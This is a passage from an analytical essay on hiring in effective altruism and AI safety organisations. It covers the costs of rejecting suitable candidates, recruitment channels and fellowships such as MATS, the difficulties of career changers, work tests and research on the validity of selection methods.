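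Employers may also misjudge the ratio. They see every bad hire they make but rarely learn what happened to the people they rejected. The manager who made a bad hire has to deal with it personally, while much of the benefit of a brilliant one goes to other people. Both effects would push employers to set the bar too high.

The right amount of caution also depends on the role. In payroll, a competent person provides nearly all the possible value, so an employer gains little by taking a risk on someone who might be brilliant. An exceptional research lead or founder may achieve many times more than a competent one. Suppose a bad hire does 1 unit of harm, 95% of good hires are worth 1 unit, and the other 5% are worth 20. The average good hire is then worth 1.95 units, and the bar falls from a 0.5 probability that the hire will be good to 0.34, even if the employer cannot tell in advance which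 candidates are exceptional.

This argument assumes that a bad hire can do only limited harm, usually because the employer can dismiss them. An employer that can dismiss people within two or three months can reasonably take more chances. Someone who stays for years, or whom colleagues trust with money or vulnerable people, may do more harm. If 5% of bad hires do 20 units of harm, C is also 1.95 and the bar returns to 0.5.

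Coefficient Giving's favourite example of a gamble that paid off is its 2015 hire of Lewis Bollard to lead its grants on farm animal welfare. It wrote publicly that Bollard, a couple of years out of law school, might not have enough experience. Its chief executive now says that Bollard's team has improved the lives of billions of animals. Chief executives tend to remember the gambles that worked, so a fair test would include every hire the foundation had similar doubts about. The case still illustrates a low C relative to B, because if Bollard had struggled, the foundation would have lost some money and perhaps a year or two in a field where it had barely started.

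### How much people differ

If the best candidates are only slightly better than the rest, an employer can fill the post quickly and accept that it may have missed someone better. It should search harder if a few people would achieve many times more than the others.

In *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), Daniel and Todd reviewed the evidence and compared fields by the share of all results that comes from the top 1% of people or companies. If everyone achieved the same, that share would be 1%.

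| Group | Measure | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in jobs such as cook | Output | 3.7% |
| Scientists with long careers | Papers written | 4.0% |
| Scientists with long careers | Citations received | about 7% |
| Everyone in the world, 2005 | Income | 21% |
| Companies funded by the startup investor Y Combinator | Market value | over 80% |

Output in the first group roughly follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that also describes height. The others have a long upper tail, which means that a few people or companies are far ahead of the rest. But as Daniel and Todd point out, long tails differ enormously in length, and the scientists' papers are barely more concentrated than the cooks' output. An employer therefore needs to know how long the tail is for a given job, because knowing only that performance "has a long tail" is not very informative.

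These figures also measure past results, which depend on luck and the market as well as ability. The top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median author on it. A reader objected that these authors are probably only a little better, with slightly better marketing, in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Another noted that almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, but a local landscaping firm does well without the world's best landscaper. Most jobs in a charity's operations team are more like landscaping. Some research may be more like writing textbooks, though a funder who backs the second-best scientist still gets useful work that the best scientist can build on.

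For hiring, the differences that matter are those an employer can foresee. Daniel and Todd found good evidence of large, foreseeable differences in science. Past citations predict later citations and prizes, and International Mathematical Olympiad scores predict later success in mathematics. They suspect that such differences are common in complex work where one person's results can grow very large, but they consider this debatable, and their review made them slightly less confident of it.

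One of their readers pointed to an example from outside hiring, a Canadian programme that rates inventions. Many inventors go ahead despite a bad rating, so we can see how the "rejected" inventions did. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. Inventors who got a bad rating may have tried less hard, but the gap is still impressive. It suggests that assessors can tell very promising cases from hopeless ones, which is much easier than telling the best finalist from the second best.

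### What better selection buys

Suppose that 100 people apply for a job, their ability follows a normal distribution, and the employer hires whoever scores highest on its assessment. The top score will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of applicants lie within one of the mean.) If the assessment has a predictive validity of 0.4, each standard deviation in score corresponds to only 0.4 of a standard deviation in performance. The person hired will then perform, on average, 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 standard deviation above the mean applicant.

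The employer could try to improve on this by attracting 200 applicants or by raising its assessment's validity to 0.5. The table compares these options, first with normally distributed performance and then with a long upper tail in which the top 1% of people produce about 9% of all output. In the long-tailed case, validity means the correlation between the score and the logarithm of output.

| | Normal: standard deviations above the average applicant | Long tail: multiple of average output |
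|---|---|---|
| 100 applicants, validity 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 200 applicants, validity 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 100 applicants, validity 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.2 |
| 100 applicants, perfect assessment | 2.5 | about 8 |

Doubling the pool adds about 0.1 standard deviations in the normal case, and the better assessment adds about 0.25. The employer would need roughly 700 applicants to get the same gain from a larger pool alone. A more valid assessment also lowers the chance that the person hired will turn out worse than the average applicant, from about 14% at a validity of 0.4 to 8% at 0.5.

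With a long tail, both changes are worth more, and improving the assessment still gains more than twice as much as enlarging the pool. The best of the 100 would produce about eight times the average (last row), but an employer with a decent assessment can expect less than a third of that. Most of the value of an exceptional candidate is lost because the employer doesn't recognise them.

The example assumes that the extra 100 applicants are as good as the first 100. If the most suitable people apply first, the extra applicants will be worse. A targeted search might bring in better ones, though, if the best people are busy in other jobs and need persuading.

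80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) reports simulations of how far the best applicant is ahead of the second best. With normally distributed ability, the gap shrinks as more people apply and settles at around 0.3 standard deviations, so losing the favourite is only a modest setback. With the long-tailed distribution they used, the gap grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain someone extraordinary. The best candidate can then be harder to replace in a round with 1,000 applicants than in one with 50. With a shorter tail than that, the gap stays the same.

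The simulations also help explain why employers report such different experiences. Several organisations had told 80,000 Hours that losing their favourite candidate was a serious setback, while another, which was hiring ten people at once, found many of its candidates about equally good. In the long-tailed simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. A fellowship with dozens of places should therefore not spend long ranking the applicants near its cut-off.

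All these gaps are between candidates' true abilities, but an employer sees only scores. A further simulation confirmed that assessment errors shrink the gaps. In the example with normally distributed ability, 100 applicants and a validity of 0.4, the top scorer is expected to outperform the runner-up by only 0.14 standard deviations, and the runner-up would have been the better hire about 46% of the time.

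### What employers say the first choice is worth

Employers in the movement put a high price on getting their first choice. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* collected answers from 25 people at a meeting of leaders, mostly from organisations that build the effective altruism community. For a typical hiring round, they said how much money would make them indifferent between their first and second choices, and between filling the post and leaving it empty. They also said how much money would compensate the whole community for not gaining a person with the same potential as a typical hire.

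| | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| First choice over second, median | $50,000 | $225,000 |
| First choice over second, mean | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| A hire over an empty post, mean | $272,000 | $1.45 million |
| Such a person joining the community, mean | $2.0 million | $7.3 million |

The means are well above the medians because a few people gave very large answers. For a typical question, the highest answers were 100 to 1,000 times the lowest. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and several said afterwards that they felt rushed and found these questions particularly hard. There were only 25 respondents. Ball put the number at seven, but that was the size of a separate, shorter survey of other organisations.

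Rethink Priorities notes that the median value of a junior second choice, $95,000, may be close to the cost of making a hire, in which case it would often be better to leave the post empty than to hire the second choice. But some respondents may have read the question differently and already subtracted the salary an employer saves by leaving the post empty. If so, the second choice would be well worth hiring.

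A commenter on *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* calculated that the averages imply an employer should be equally happy with its first choice working about two-thirds of full time or its second choice working full time, for the same salary. The commenter found this hard to believe of most jobs and suggested two reasons why the answers might be too high. One was hindsight, since respondents had probably seen their first choices at work but not the runners-up.

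The other was measurement error. The SAT, the American university admissions test, is far more reliable than most hiring processes. Yet around 2010, the difference between two students' scores on one section, scored from 200 to 800, had a standard error of 40 to 45 points. Even the SAT could not reliably identify the best student in a large group of good ones. If an employer ran the same hiring round five times with different questions and got three or four different winners, probably none of those winners would be far ahead of the others.

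A reply in the same discussion defended thorough hiring on other grounds. It argued that the survey compares the top two candidates after a long evaluation, and that an employer that skipped the evaluation might end up with its tenth choice or worse. This is a fair reason to assess candidates well, but it doesn't support the large gap between the first and second choices.

The example of the 100 applicants gives another reason to doubt that gap. If ability is normally distributed, the average applicant is about seven times as far behind the top scorer as the runner-up is, however well the assessment predicts performance. So if a junior runner-up is worth $89,000 less than the first choice, the average applicant is worth about $620,000 less. Hiring that person would leave the employer about $350,000 worse off than hiring nobody, which seems far too much for a junior post. Either the respondents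 exaggerated the gap, or a few candidates are far ahead of the rest and the assessments can identify them.

The answers about the community are the least certain, but they help in estimating the field's loss. On average, respondents said that the community gaining a junior person good enough to hire was worth 23 times the gap between their first and second choices. Suppose an employer wrongly rejects such a person in favour of someone who would have stayed in the movement anyway. If the rejected person has more than about a 4% chance of leaving for good, the community's expected loss is larger than the employer's. If the true value is only a tenth of what respondents said, that chance would have to be more than about 44%.

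## Finding candidates: open calls, personal networks and fellowships

An employer loses as much when a suitable person never hears about a job as when it rejects that person, and it is even less likely to find out that it missed them. The way it looks for candidates also affects what share of applicants are suitable.

Suppose an employer uses the test from the earlier example, which passes 70% of suited people and 10% of unsuited ones. An advertisement brings 300 applicants, 30 of them suited. On average, 21 suited and 27 unsuited people pass, so 44% of those who pass are suited. If the employer asks colleagues for names instead, it might get 20 people, 8 of them suited. On average, 5.6 suited and 1.2 unsuited people then pass, so 82% of those who pass are suited, and the employer marks only 20 tests instead of 300. But it misses suited people its colleagues don't know. If ability among suited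 people follows a normal distribution, the best of 30 is on average about 0.6 standard deviations better than the best of 8, though an employer using an imperfect test would get only part of that gain.

The table compares six ways of forming a pool. The errors in the last column are inferences from how each channel works.

| Channel | Main cost | Whom it reaches | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
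| Public advertisement | Assessors' time, and far more of applicants' time | Anyone who sees it and feels confident enough to apply | Rejects suited people through hurried reading. Lets in some unsuited ones because there are so many. |
| Job board | Little to post, then the same assessment | People already looking for this kind of work | Misses people who aren't looking |
| Referral | A few conversations, sometimes a reward | People whom staff and their contacts know | Misses strangers. Lets in unsuited people when a friend's word replaces a test. |
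| Direct approach | Hours of searching and persuasion per person | People busy in other jobs | Misses people whose job titles hide what they do |
| Shared directory | Little per employer, plus upkeep | People who signed up or narrowly missed another post | Repeats the mistakes of whoever compiled it |
| Fellowship | Stipends, and weeks of mentors' time | Mostly junior researchers who can spare several months | Misses people who can't take part. Lets in people who do well only under close supervision. |

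### Advertisements and job boards

Applicants put in most of the hours that an open call takes. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one person who applied to MATS for winter 2026 reported spending 22 hours, including 13 on applications to particular mentors, and got no offer. Most applicants drop out earlier, but if the roughly 2,200 people who applied for the following summer spent only four hours each, the total was about 8,800 hours, or some five years of full-time work. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, shortened its application in 2026 for this reason. The main form should now take most people under an hour, and each mentor's section 15 to 30 minutes.

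The number of applicants varies widely. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for one special projects post. An 80,000 Hours staff member recalled that the most applications one of its own openings had received was about 500, but doubted that most jobs draw hundreds of people from the movement. The 80,000 Hours job board listed 715 jobs at the time, and perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 people consider themselves effective altruists. Even if all 10,000 were looking for work, each would have to apply for 14 jobs for every job to get 200 applicants from the movement, so many jobs on the board must get very few.

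Employers can also miss people by advertising on only one job board. According to *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*, the board grew from about 1,500 monthly visitors at the start of 2025 to about 7,900 in 2026. In a survey of its visitors, 48% said they used no other popular board to look for jobs in the movement.

Public channels can reach people who have never looked at these boards. In May 2026 a former Google employee posted an appeal on LinkedIn to people who had lost their jobs, and 27 of them arranged calls within a day. *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* reports that the appeal, later run as a paid advertisement, had appeared on screens 118,000 times by early June. Some outsiders are clearly interested, but an employer can't tell from the number of calls how many callers could do a particular job.

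The wording of an advertisement affects who applies, and improving it costs almost nothing. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, described the difficulty of conveying "highly skilled" in a reply to *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026). According to West, "senior" puts off talented young people, and "apply if you can do X" mostly tests self-confidence. "Apply if you have done X" is easier to check but excludes anyone who hasn't held a very similar job. Another reader, Mark Aiken, suggested listing the actual duties, which can spare an employer unsuitable applications. Aiken would apply for a post as "HR manager" at a growing organisation, but not if the advertisement mentioned setting pay and complying with employment law in several countries.

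### Referrals, direct approaches and directories

West's remaining option was to ask trusted contacts for names. Such contacts understand what "highly skilled" means, but West admitted that this method never finds anyone outside their circle. Some programmes pay for referrals, such as Pivotal, which offers $1,000 for recommending someone but pays only if it accepts that person. The reward gives people a reason to think through everyone they know, but it doesn't help candidates nobody in the field has met.

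Approaching people directly can reach those who are happy in another job and would never read an advertisement. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that it had restarted its headhunting programme, which it now calls "sourcing". In the summer of 2026, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed a job at 80,000 Hours for a "Headhunting Product Specialist", so the programme is presumably still growing. A service like this spreads the cost of searching over many employers, but it may also give many of them the same shortlist.

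Searching a shared directory takes even less work. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people move into this kind of work, keeps one. A contributor to *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* would take 10 to 15 names from it, interview a handful and make an offer. Whether this works depends on what share of the people listed suit the job. If 10% do, there is a 28% chance that a random dozen includes nobody suitable, but if 30% do, the chance is about 1%.

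*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests a shared database of promising people whom programmes have rejected. Many application forms already ask for permission to share a candidate's details, so some of the legal groundwork is done. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write letters of recommendation for strong applicants they reject, which would save other fellowships some of the reviewing. Employers should use such lists only to add candidates. If they also treat absence from a list as a bad sign, they will repeat the mistake of any programme that overlooked a good candidate.

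Animal advocates can similarly use Hive, an online community for people working to help farmed animals. Its 2024 survey found that many members use it to find jobs and volunteer work. Its members are disproportionately in North America and Western Europe, so an employer hiring someone to run a campaign in West Africa would probably also need to search elsewhere.

### How fellowships became the main route

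The employers that MATS interviewed wanted first-hand evidence of a candidate's work but had too few supervisors to try out juniors themselves. A fellowship solves both problems, because donors pay for the trial and the mentor, who often works for one of the employers, watches the fellow work for about three months. Some employers now run their own fellowships, including Anthropic, which has one in AI safety research.

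Several of the employers told MATS that even after three months they could not tell an independent researcher from one who works well only with close guidance.

The programmes have grown fast. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, accepted about 300 people in a single round in 2025. MATS now runs three cohorts a year. Zurek's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing fellowships in 2026 probably includes some people more than once, since fellows often move from one programme to the next. A study of alumni found that 13 people had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, and another 13 between GovAI and ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge.

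Research fellowships like Pivotal's accept between 1% and 5% of applicants, and Pivotal itself usually accepts about 3%. An applicant to ERA's winter 2026 programme, commenting on *Apply to the Cambridge ERA AI Winter 2026 Fellowship*, had heard that there were more than 3,000 applications for 30 places, or about 1%. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, to 4.3% in summer 2025. That fall may not be typical, as one person who follows these programmes guesses that rates elsewhere have barely changed in two years because places have grown as fast as applications.

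These rates depend heavily on who counts as an applicant. The 4.3% rate for summer 2025 includes everyone who submitted the first form, but the rate was about 7% among people who completed every stage. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the full figures for summer 2026.

| Summer 2026 at MATS | People | Share who got an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 5.7% |
| Passed the first stage | 1,991 | 6.3% |
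| Reached the mentors' stage | 804 | 15.7% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 66.7% |

The rates also differed between subjects. Among people who chose the experimental track, 6.4% got an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for computing infrastructure. (Applicants could choose several tracks, so these groups overlap.)

Even an accurate acceptance rate is a poor guide to a person's chance of getting into the field. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten fellowships, and each fellowship has 30 places. Every fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but 300 of the 1,000 people (30%) get a place if nobody takes two. Programmes look more selective when each person applies to more of them.

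Many fellowships leave places empty, so a low acceptance rate doesn't always mean that a programme is full. If places are empty because reviewers rushed, a programme that receives thousands of applications could fill them by reconsidering the people it narrowly rejected. If none of the rejected applicants could do the work, it should look for applicants somewhere new.

Relying on fellowships also affects what kind of candidates employers get. In late 2025 one employer complained that the typical MATS fellow had become less useful to the field as the programme grew, and that half could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. A leader of MATS rejected this, citing rising mentor ratings, coding scores and job placements. Both largely attributed their disagreement to a change in what mentors want. More and more mentors look for people who can carry out machine learning research,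 and care less whether they have thought about the field's strategy. A MATS place may therefore not be evidence of strategic judgement.

People who aren't researchers have far fewer programmes to choose from. The organisers of one new residency counted about seven fellowships for non-researchers, with some 300 fellows in 2026. MATS added a track for founders and fieldbuilders that autumn.

### Arriving from another career

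These programmes don't easily reach people like Marais, a freelance web designer. After becoming worried about AI in late 2025, Marais redesigned the events page of one AI safety organisation and the whole website of another, both unpaid. Marais also took courses and went to a conference, where people said these skills were badly needed. After six months of treating paid work "like a side project", Marais had some promising leads but no contract.

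Two people seeking to make a similar move, one from business operations and one from technology, tried in 2026 to find out how common this is. They approached about 20 organisations and based their first report on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply. All but one of the respondents said or implied that they mostly hired generalists through personal connections. Open rounds had often brought few applicants, or applicants who knew too little about the field. AI-written applications had made matters worse, because a good essay is no longer evidence that the applicant can think clearly.

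The respondents disagreed about what to look for in candidates. Some put commitment to the mission first because they thought a new hire could learn the rest. Others put professional skill first, reasoning that anyone willing to accept the pay must care about the mission. Some hiring managers may also have mistaken unfamiliarity with the field's vocabulary for a lack of commitment. Employers could therefore judge the same candidate very differently. One small research organisation filled its operations post without difficulty through a referral.

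The pair then held 25 more interviews, 18 with professionals trying to enter the field, who had worked for 15 years on average, and 7 with people on the hiring side. Nine of the professionals did not know which qualifications or activities employers valued. One, with ten years in product development, heard that building something would show initiative, but nobody could say what to build. Five of the seven people on the hiring side described questions about values that mainly tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Seven of the 18 professionals felt they could no longer keep trying.

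Employers also had reasons to be cautious. One found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. But another said that at least 20 people in each round looked qualified to go further.

These interviews are good evidence that outsiders struggle to find a way in, but much weaker evidence of how many suitable people the field loses. Most of the 18 professionals came forward after the first report, which was about how hard the move is, so people who had moved easily had less reason to volunteer. The interviewers did not separate those who had found jobs from those still looking, and could not check who would have done a job well. Few of the employers in the first round did technical research. The interviewers also had a personal stake, since they were looking for work in the field and had started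 with the idea of creating a fellowship for people like themselves. They acknowledge most of these problems.

### The dispute over hiring through networks

The best argument for hiring through networks is that acquaintances know more about the candidate. A mentor has seen how a fellow reacts when an experiment fails and whether the fellow notices mistakes without help. A CV doesn't show these things, and an interview shows little of them. That is why the employers MATS interviewed trusted such experience even more than publications. Knowing the referee also helps. If a colleague has praised three people before and all three did well, the colleague's praise for a fourth is some evidence that this person will do well too.

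Aiken objected that if everyone hires from their own circle, the community doesn't grow and the same people play "musical chairs". The community is also rather uniform. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* had 2,078 respondents, of whom 34% lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain and about 7% in low- and middle-income countries, where most of the world's people live. Of those who gave their gender, 69% were men, and of those who gave their ethnicity, 75% were white. The median age was 31. Nearly 80% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 200.

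The survey covers the effective altruism movement rather than the staff of AI safety organisations, and nobody knows how well its respondents represent even the movement. The community could also have this makeup without any bias in hiring, since people find effective altruism through universities and English-language writing. But an employer that asks this community to suggest candidates will get mostly people like its existing members.

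Outsiders describe several barriers. A reader of Zurek's review pointed out that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, particularly Britain, and the few open worldwide are for technical people. In-person work tests that last several days require travel and sometimes a visa. Khvostov adds that people in the field write for readers who already know the movement's culture and British and American career customs, and translation alone doesn't explain these.

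Some people also suspect age discrimination. When West remarked that "senior" in a job title attracts "untalented old people", a reader objected and recalled an online BlueDot session where many participants thought employers had rejected them for their age. West denied any reluctance to hire older people and said the problem was that "senior" refers to both age and skill. A public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in American government, heard from several people that former officials are too rigid for AI safety. The specialist replied that public health staff constantly have to act on incomplete information. These accounts describe candidates' experiences of the field, but don't show how often employers reject people for such reasons.

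Much of the disagreement is about how long a newcomer needs to learn the field. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, gergo (2025) writes that experienced professionals often fail early in a hiring round because they lack "context", even when they have the skills. Several employers in the 2026 interviews thought a capable senior person could pick up enough context in weeks. One had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience who did so and made the organisation much more effective. A former head of a regional AI safety group doubted that this usually works without a great deal of personal mentoring, and warned that an employer may be unable to promote someone who never comes to understand the field's strategy. Rejecting outsiders for lacking context is a waste if they could learn it in a month, but it may be reasonable if learning it takes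 a year and a mentor, at least for jobs that involve strategy, where context matters much more than it does for an accountant.

The argument over whether experienced fieldbuilders exist outside the community has the same crux. A critic of Zurek's review cited the Sierra Club, an environmental group with about 4 million members and chapters in every American state, and estimated that such movements employ tens of thousands of organisers, many of them on LinkedIn. Zurek had told an earlier commenter that such people are hard to find on LinkedIn because their job titles probably don't mention fieldbuilding. That seems a weak obstacle, since an employer could search for "organiser" or "chapter director". Her stronger point is that even a junior fieldbuilder needs to understand the risks from AI and know many people in the field. An employer could test this by inviting 20 organisers from other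 movements to spend a week on the background reading and then take the same work test as its usual candidates.

An employer can also use its network to find candidates without relying on it to choose between them. The case for richer information is about how to judge candidates, while most of the objections are about who gets considered. If recommended candidates and strangers take the same test, and markers don't know which is which, a recommendation gets someone into the pool but doesn't improve their score. The employer can check references once it has a short list. Strangers would still have less convincing references, so Aiken suggests giving outsiders short paid contracts, for example to write a communications plan or improve a recruitment process. The employer gets useful work and, like a fellowship mentor, sees how the person works before deciding whether to offer a longer role.

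## Screening applications and setting work tests

The employer has to choose a few applicants to interview. Before reading any applications, it should work out what the job requires.

The CEA recruiter who thinks employers reject too many good people advises hiring managers to list the tasks the new person will do, then the abilities that predict doing those tasks well, ideally before seeing any applications. Psychologists who study hiring call this job analysis. The recruiter says managers should then assess candidates only on the listed abilities.

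The recruiter's example is a manager hiring a first executive assistant. Without doing a job analysis, the manager imagines someone warm and careful who writes excellent emails and knows effective altruism well, and so tests for writing, warmth and knowledge of cause areas. The job goes to a recent graduate who writes beautifully but slowly, loses track of competing priorities and struggles with unfamiliar tasks. Someone very organised who writes slightly clunky English might have done far better.

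| Task | Ability | Level needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the manager's commitments in order | Tracking competing priorities | As high as possible |
| Handle unfamiliar requests | Working without instructions | High |
| Answer emails | Quick, clear writing | Adequate |
| Deal with people in the movement | Knowledge of effective altruism | Basic, and a new hire can learn it |

The manager tested the last two abilities and demanded excellence in both. Suppose 80% of applicants write well enough for the job, including the 20% of applicants who write superbly, and writing ability is unrelated to how organised someone is. A test that passes only superb writers will reject the most organised applicant 80% of the time, compared with 20% for a test that passes all adequate writers.

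The recruiter also knew of an applicant for a research engineering job who had to take a general software engineering test, though the job was probably mostly a particular kind of machine learning work. Employers sometimes choose a test because it is easy to run. If they have nothing better, they can at least set a low pass mark.

Job analysis can also change which job the employer advertises. *Perhaps the highest leverage meta-skill* (Woods and Amber Dawn, 2022) suggests listing the tasks before choosing a title. A manager who wants an executive assistant but lists mostly research tasks should hire a research assistant.

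Some employers don't know in advance which tasks matter most. Mieux Donner, a French charity that encourages people to give to effective charities, had money for two new staff in 2026 but was unsure where extra work would help. Its *From job posting to hire* describes how the charity advertised four broad roles and planned to shape the jobs around the best candidates. It still gave the most marks for the tasks it expected to make up most of the work.

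### Two hiring rounds in numbers

CEA published figures for 12 vacancies from January 2021 to April 2022. For one of them, product manager of EffectiveAltruism.org, 52 people applied. CEA gave 28 of them a screening interview, set 20 a trial task, interviewed 7 again, gave 2 a work trial and hired 1. A work trial takes about 20 hours, but it comes last, so few people do one. In CEA's main hiring rounds, people who got past the application form spent an estimated average of 1.9 hours on the remaining stages.

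CEA first reported hiring 2.4% of the applicants for its seven main roles. A reader pointed out that seven hires from about 54 applications per role makes 1.85%. The higher figure left out a role for which CEA had hired nobody. CEA agreed that the lower figure was more useful to people wondering about their chances, and updated the post.

The reader and a CEA staff member disagreed on whether CEA was unusually selective. According to data from Ashby, which makes recruiting software, fast-growing technology companies hired about 4% of applicants for product manager jobs. The reader noted that these companies had made offers to about 8% and half of those people had declined, while CEA had made one offer among 52 applicants. The staff member replied that the number of applicants depends heavily on where a job is advertised. CEA's next product manager vacancy appeared on some outside job boards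 and drew 113 applicants, though CEA's standard hadn't changed. None of the finalists in the first round had held the title of product manager, which the staff member thought would be surprising at Ashby's customers.

CEA is right that the share of applicants hired is a poor measure of the hiring bar. The acceptance rate is better evidence for the reader's view that such jobs are hard to get, even if the bar is ordinary. All seven people who received offers for CEA's main roles accepted. If each had been as likely to refuse as the candidates in Ashby's data, the chance of this would have been less than 1%. So CEA's candidates either wanted the job more or had fewer alternatives.

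About 2,200 people applied for the MATS summer 2026 fellowship, and MATS used language models for much of the early reading. The models first removed the few applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then scored the other applications against written criteria. On the experimental track, about 600 of the highest scorers then applied to "streams", research projects led by one or more mentors. MATS let some others in by special routes. Across all tracks, mentors looked more closely at 519 people, usually through an interview or work test, and MATS made 126 offers.

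The score for the experimental track combined three marks:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up 50% of the technical mark, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS also scaled the research mark by how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams. A direct match left the mark unchanged, a looser match multiplied it by 0.85 and a distant match multiplied it by 0.60.

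Suppose the models mark Ruth, the imagined software engineer, on scales from 0 to 4. She gets 3 for research, 2 for machine learning engineering, 4 for software, 3 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills, but the models judge her research distant from the streams. Her technical mark is 2.8 and her total is 2.33, slightly below the average of 2.46 among people who reached the mentors. If the models had judged her research directly relevant, her total would have been 2.93, above that average, whereas an extra mark for machine learning engineering would have added less than 0.2.

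MATS set these weights by judgement, according to *Are the composite weights right?*, one of its reviews of the round. It later calculated which weights would have best predicted the mentors' choices, and the improvement over the original weights was small and uncertain.

### How losses compound

Every stage of a hiring round rejects some suitable candidates, so a round can lose many of them even if each stage seems fairly reliable. Suppose a round has four stages, each of which passes 85% of the suitable candidates who reach it. If errors at different stages are independent, only about 52% (0.85⁴) of suitable candidates pass all four.

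| Suited people kept at each stage | Left after two stages | Left after four stages |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 85% | 72% | 52% |
| 70% | 49% | 24% |

Stages that share a weakness, such as favouring quick writers, lose fewer suited applicants overall because they wrongly reject many of the same people. If all four stages made identical mistakes, they would together keep 85% of suited applicants, but the last three would not remove any unsuited applicants whom the first had missed.

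Hiring in several stages is meant to remove unsuited people. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants are suited to the job, and each of four stages passes about 85% of the suited people and half of the unsuited people who reach it. On average, 5.2 suited and 5.6 unsuited applicants remain at the end, so the suited share rises from 10% to 48%. An employer can drop any stage that removes few unsuited people, and set low pass marks on quick early tests.

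An organisation can also carry scores forward, so that an excellent result at one stage makes up for a weak one at another. Mieux Donner let strong scores offset weak ones within each stage. One candidate scored 9 out of 10 on almost every practical task but close to zero on tests of personality and problem-solving, and the total fell 0.1 or 0.2 points short of passing. The charity let the candidate through and is still unsure whether it should have.

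### Designing and marking a work test

Work tests were central to Open Philanthropy's hiring. After a basic screening, candidates took at least one paid test before any interview. Staff marked the answers without knowing who had written them, and generally advanced only people who met a standard set in advance. Anya Hunt, the recruiting manager, mostly replaced cover letters with an answer typed into a form, because the letters' varied layouts made them hard to anonymise.

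Most of the foundation's rounds had two or three tests. The early tests checked for basic ability in a skill such as writing. Later ones allowed a wider range of good answers, so that candidates could show creativity and judgement. Hunt admitted that some early versions were flawed and caused applicants unnecessary work or stress. The foundation began paying people to try out new tests, and sometimes went through several versions in a year before it was satisfied. The tests also gave candidates a sense of the work, and a few found the tasks so dull that they withdrew.

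Woods and Amber Dawn recommend making the task as close to the job as possible. An employer hiring an editor can ask candidates to edit something. When Woods was hiring someone to start a recruitment agency, she had candidates interview her for a pretend job. The instructions should include a checklist of everything the candidate must do, because otherwise the test partly measures who guessed what the employer wanted.

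The same guide suggests that two colleagues each score every application from 1 to 5. An applicant advances if both scores are at least 4 and drops out if both are 2 or less, and the hiring manager decides the other cases. This doubles the reading time but limits the damage from one careless marker. The guide also suggests asking applicants to rate their own knowledge of effective altruism and reading the applications with the highest ratings first, which is quick but favours confident applicants.

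At Mieux Donner, one person marked everything. At first they had no written descriptions of what a 6 or an 8 looked like, and their standard drifted. With the descriptions, they gave nearly the same scores when they marked five applications again a month later. Five is a small sample, and the scores could still have been biased in a consistent way, which a second marker might have noticed.

Mieux Donner also found that the weights assigned to assessments may not match their actual influence on the ranking. For one hiring stage, it had planned to give practical tasks two-thirds of the weight and the personality and problem-solving tests one-third. But the test scores were much more spread out than the task scores, so the tests would have influenced the ranking more than intended. To correct for this, the charity changed the weights to 75% for the tasks and 25% for the tests.

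### Résumés and range restriction

Hunt said that impressive résumés "do a surprisingly bad job of predicting work test performance". Similarly, Mieux Donner found that scores on its written application were almost uncorrelated with scores on its long practical task. The charity received 424 written applications, of which 189 passed. Of those applicants, 163 went on to the practical task and 27 passed it. Nine people reached the final interview, and the charity hired three.

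Some of this is a statistical effect called range restriction. Only people who had done well on the application took the task, so their application scores were fairly similar, which weakens any correlation. If the true correlation among all 424 applicants had been 0.4, it would have been about 0.25 among the top 45%. Mieux Donner found almost no correlation, so the application was probably a weak predictor even allowing for this effect. Open Philanthropy gave no figures, but its basic screening would have had a similar effect.

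Neither employer compared résumés with later job performance. A degree or a long project may be evidence of persistence, which a short task can't measure.

### What the research on hiring methods has found

Studies of ordinary employers compare people's results on selection methods with their later job performance, usually as rated by supervisors. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of this research. Work samples, the psychologists' term for tests that resemble the job, had the highest predictive validity. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that most of these estimates of validity were too high.

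| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end in 2022 (about 90% of settings do better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same planned questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
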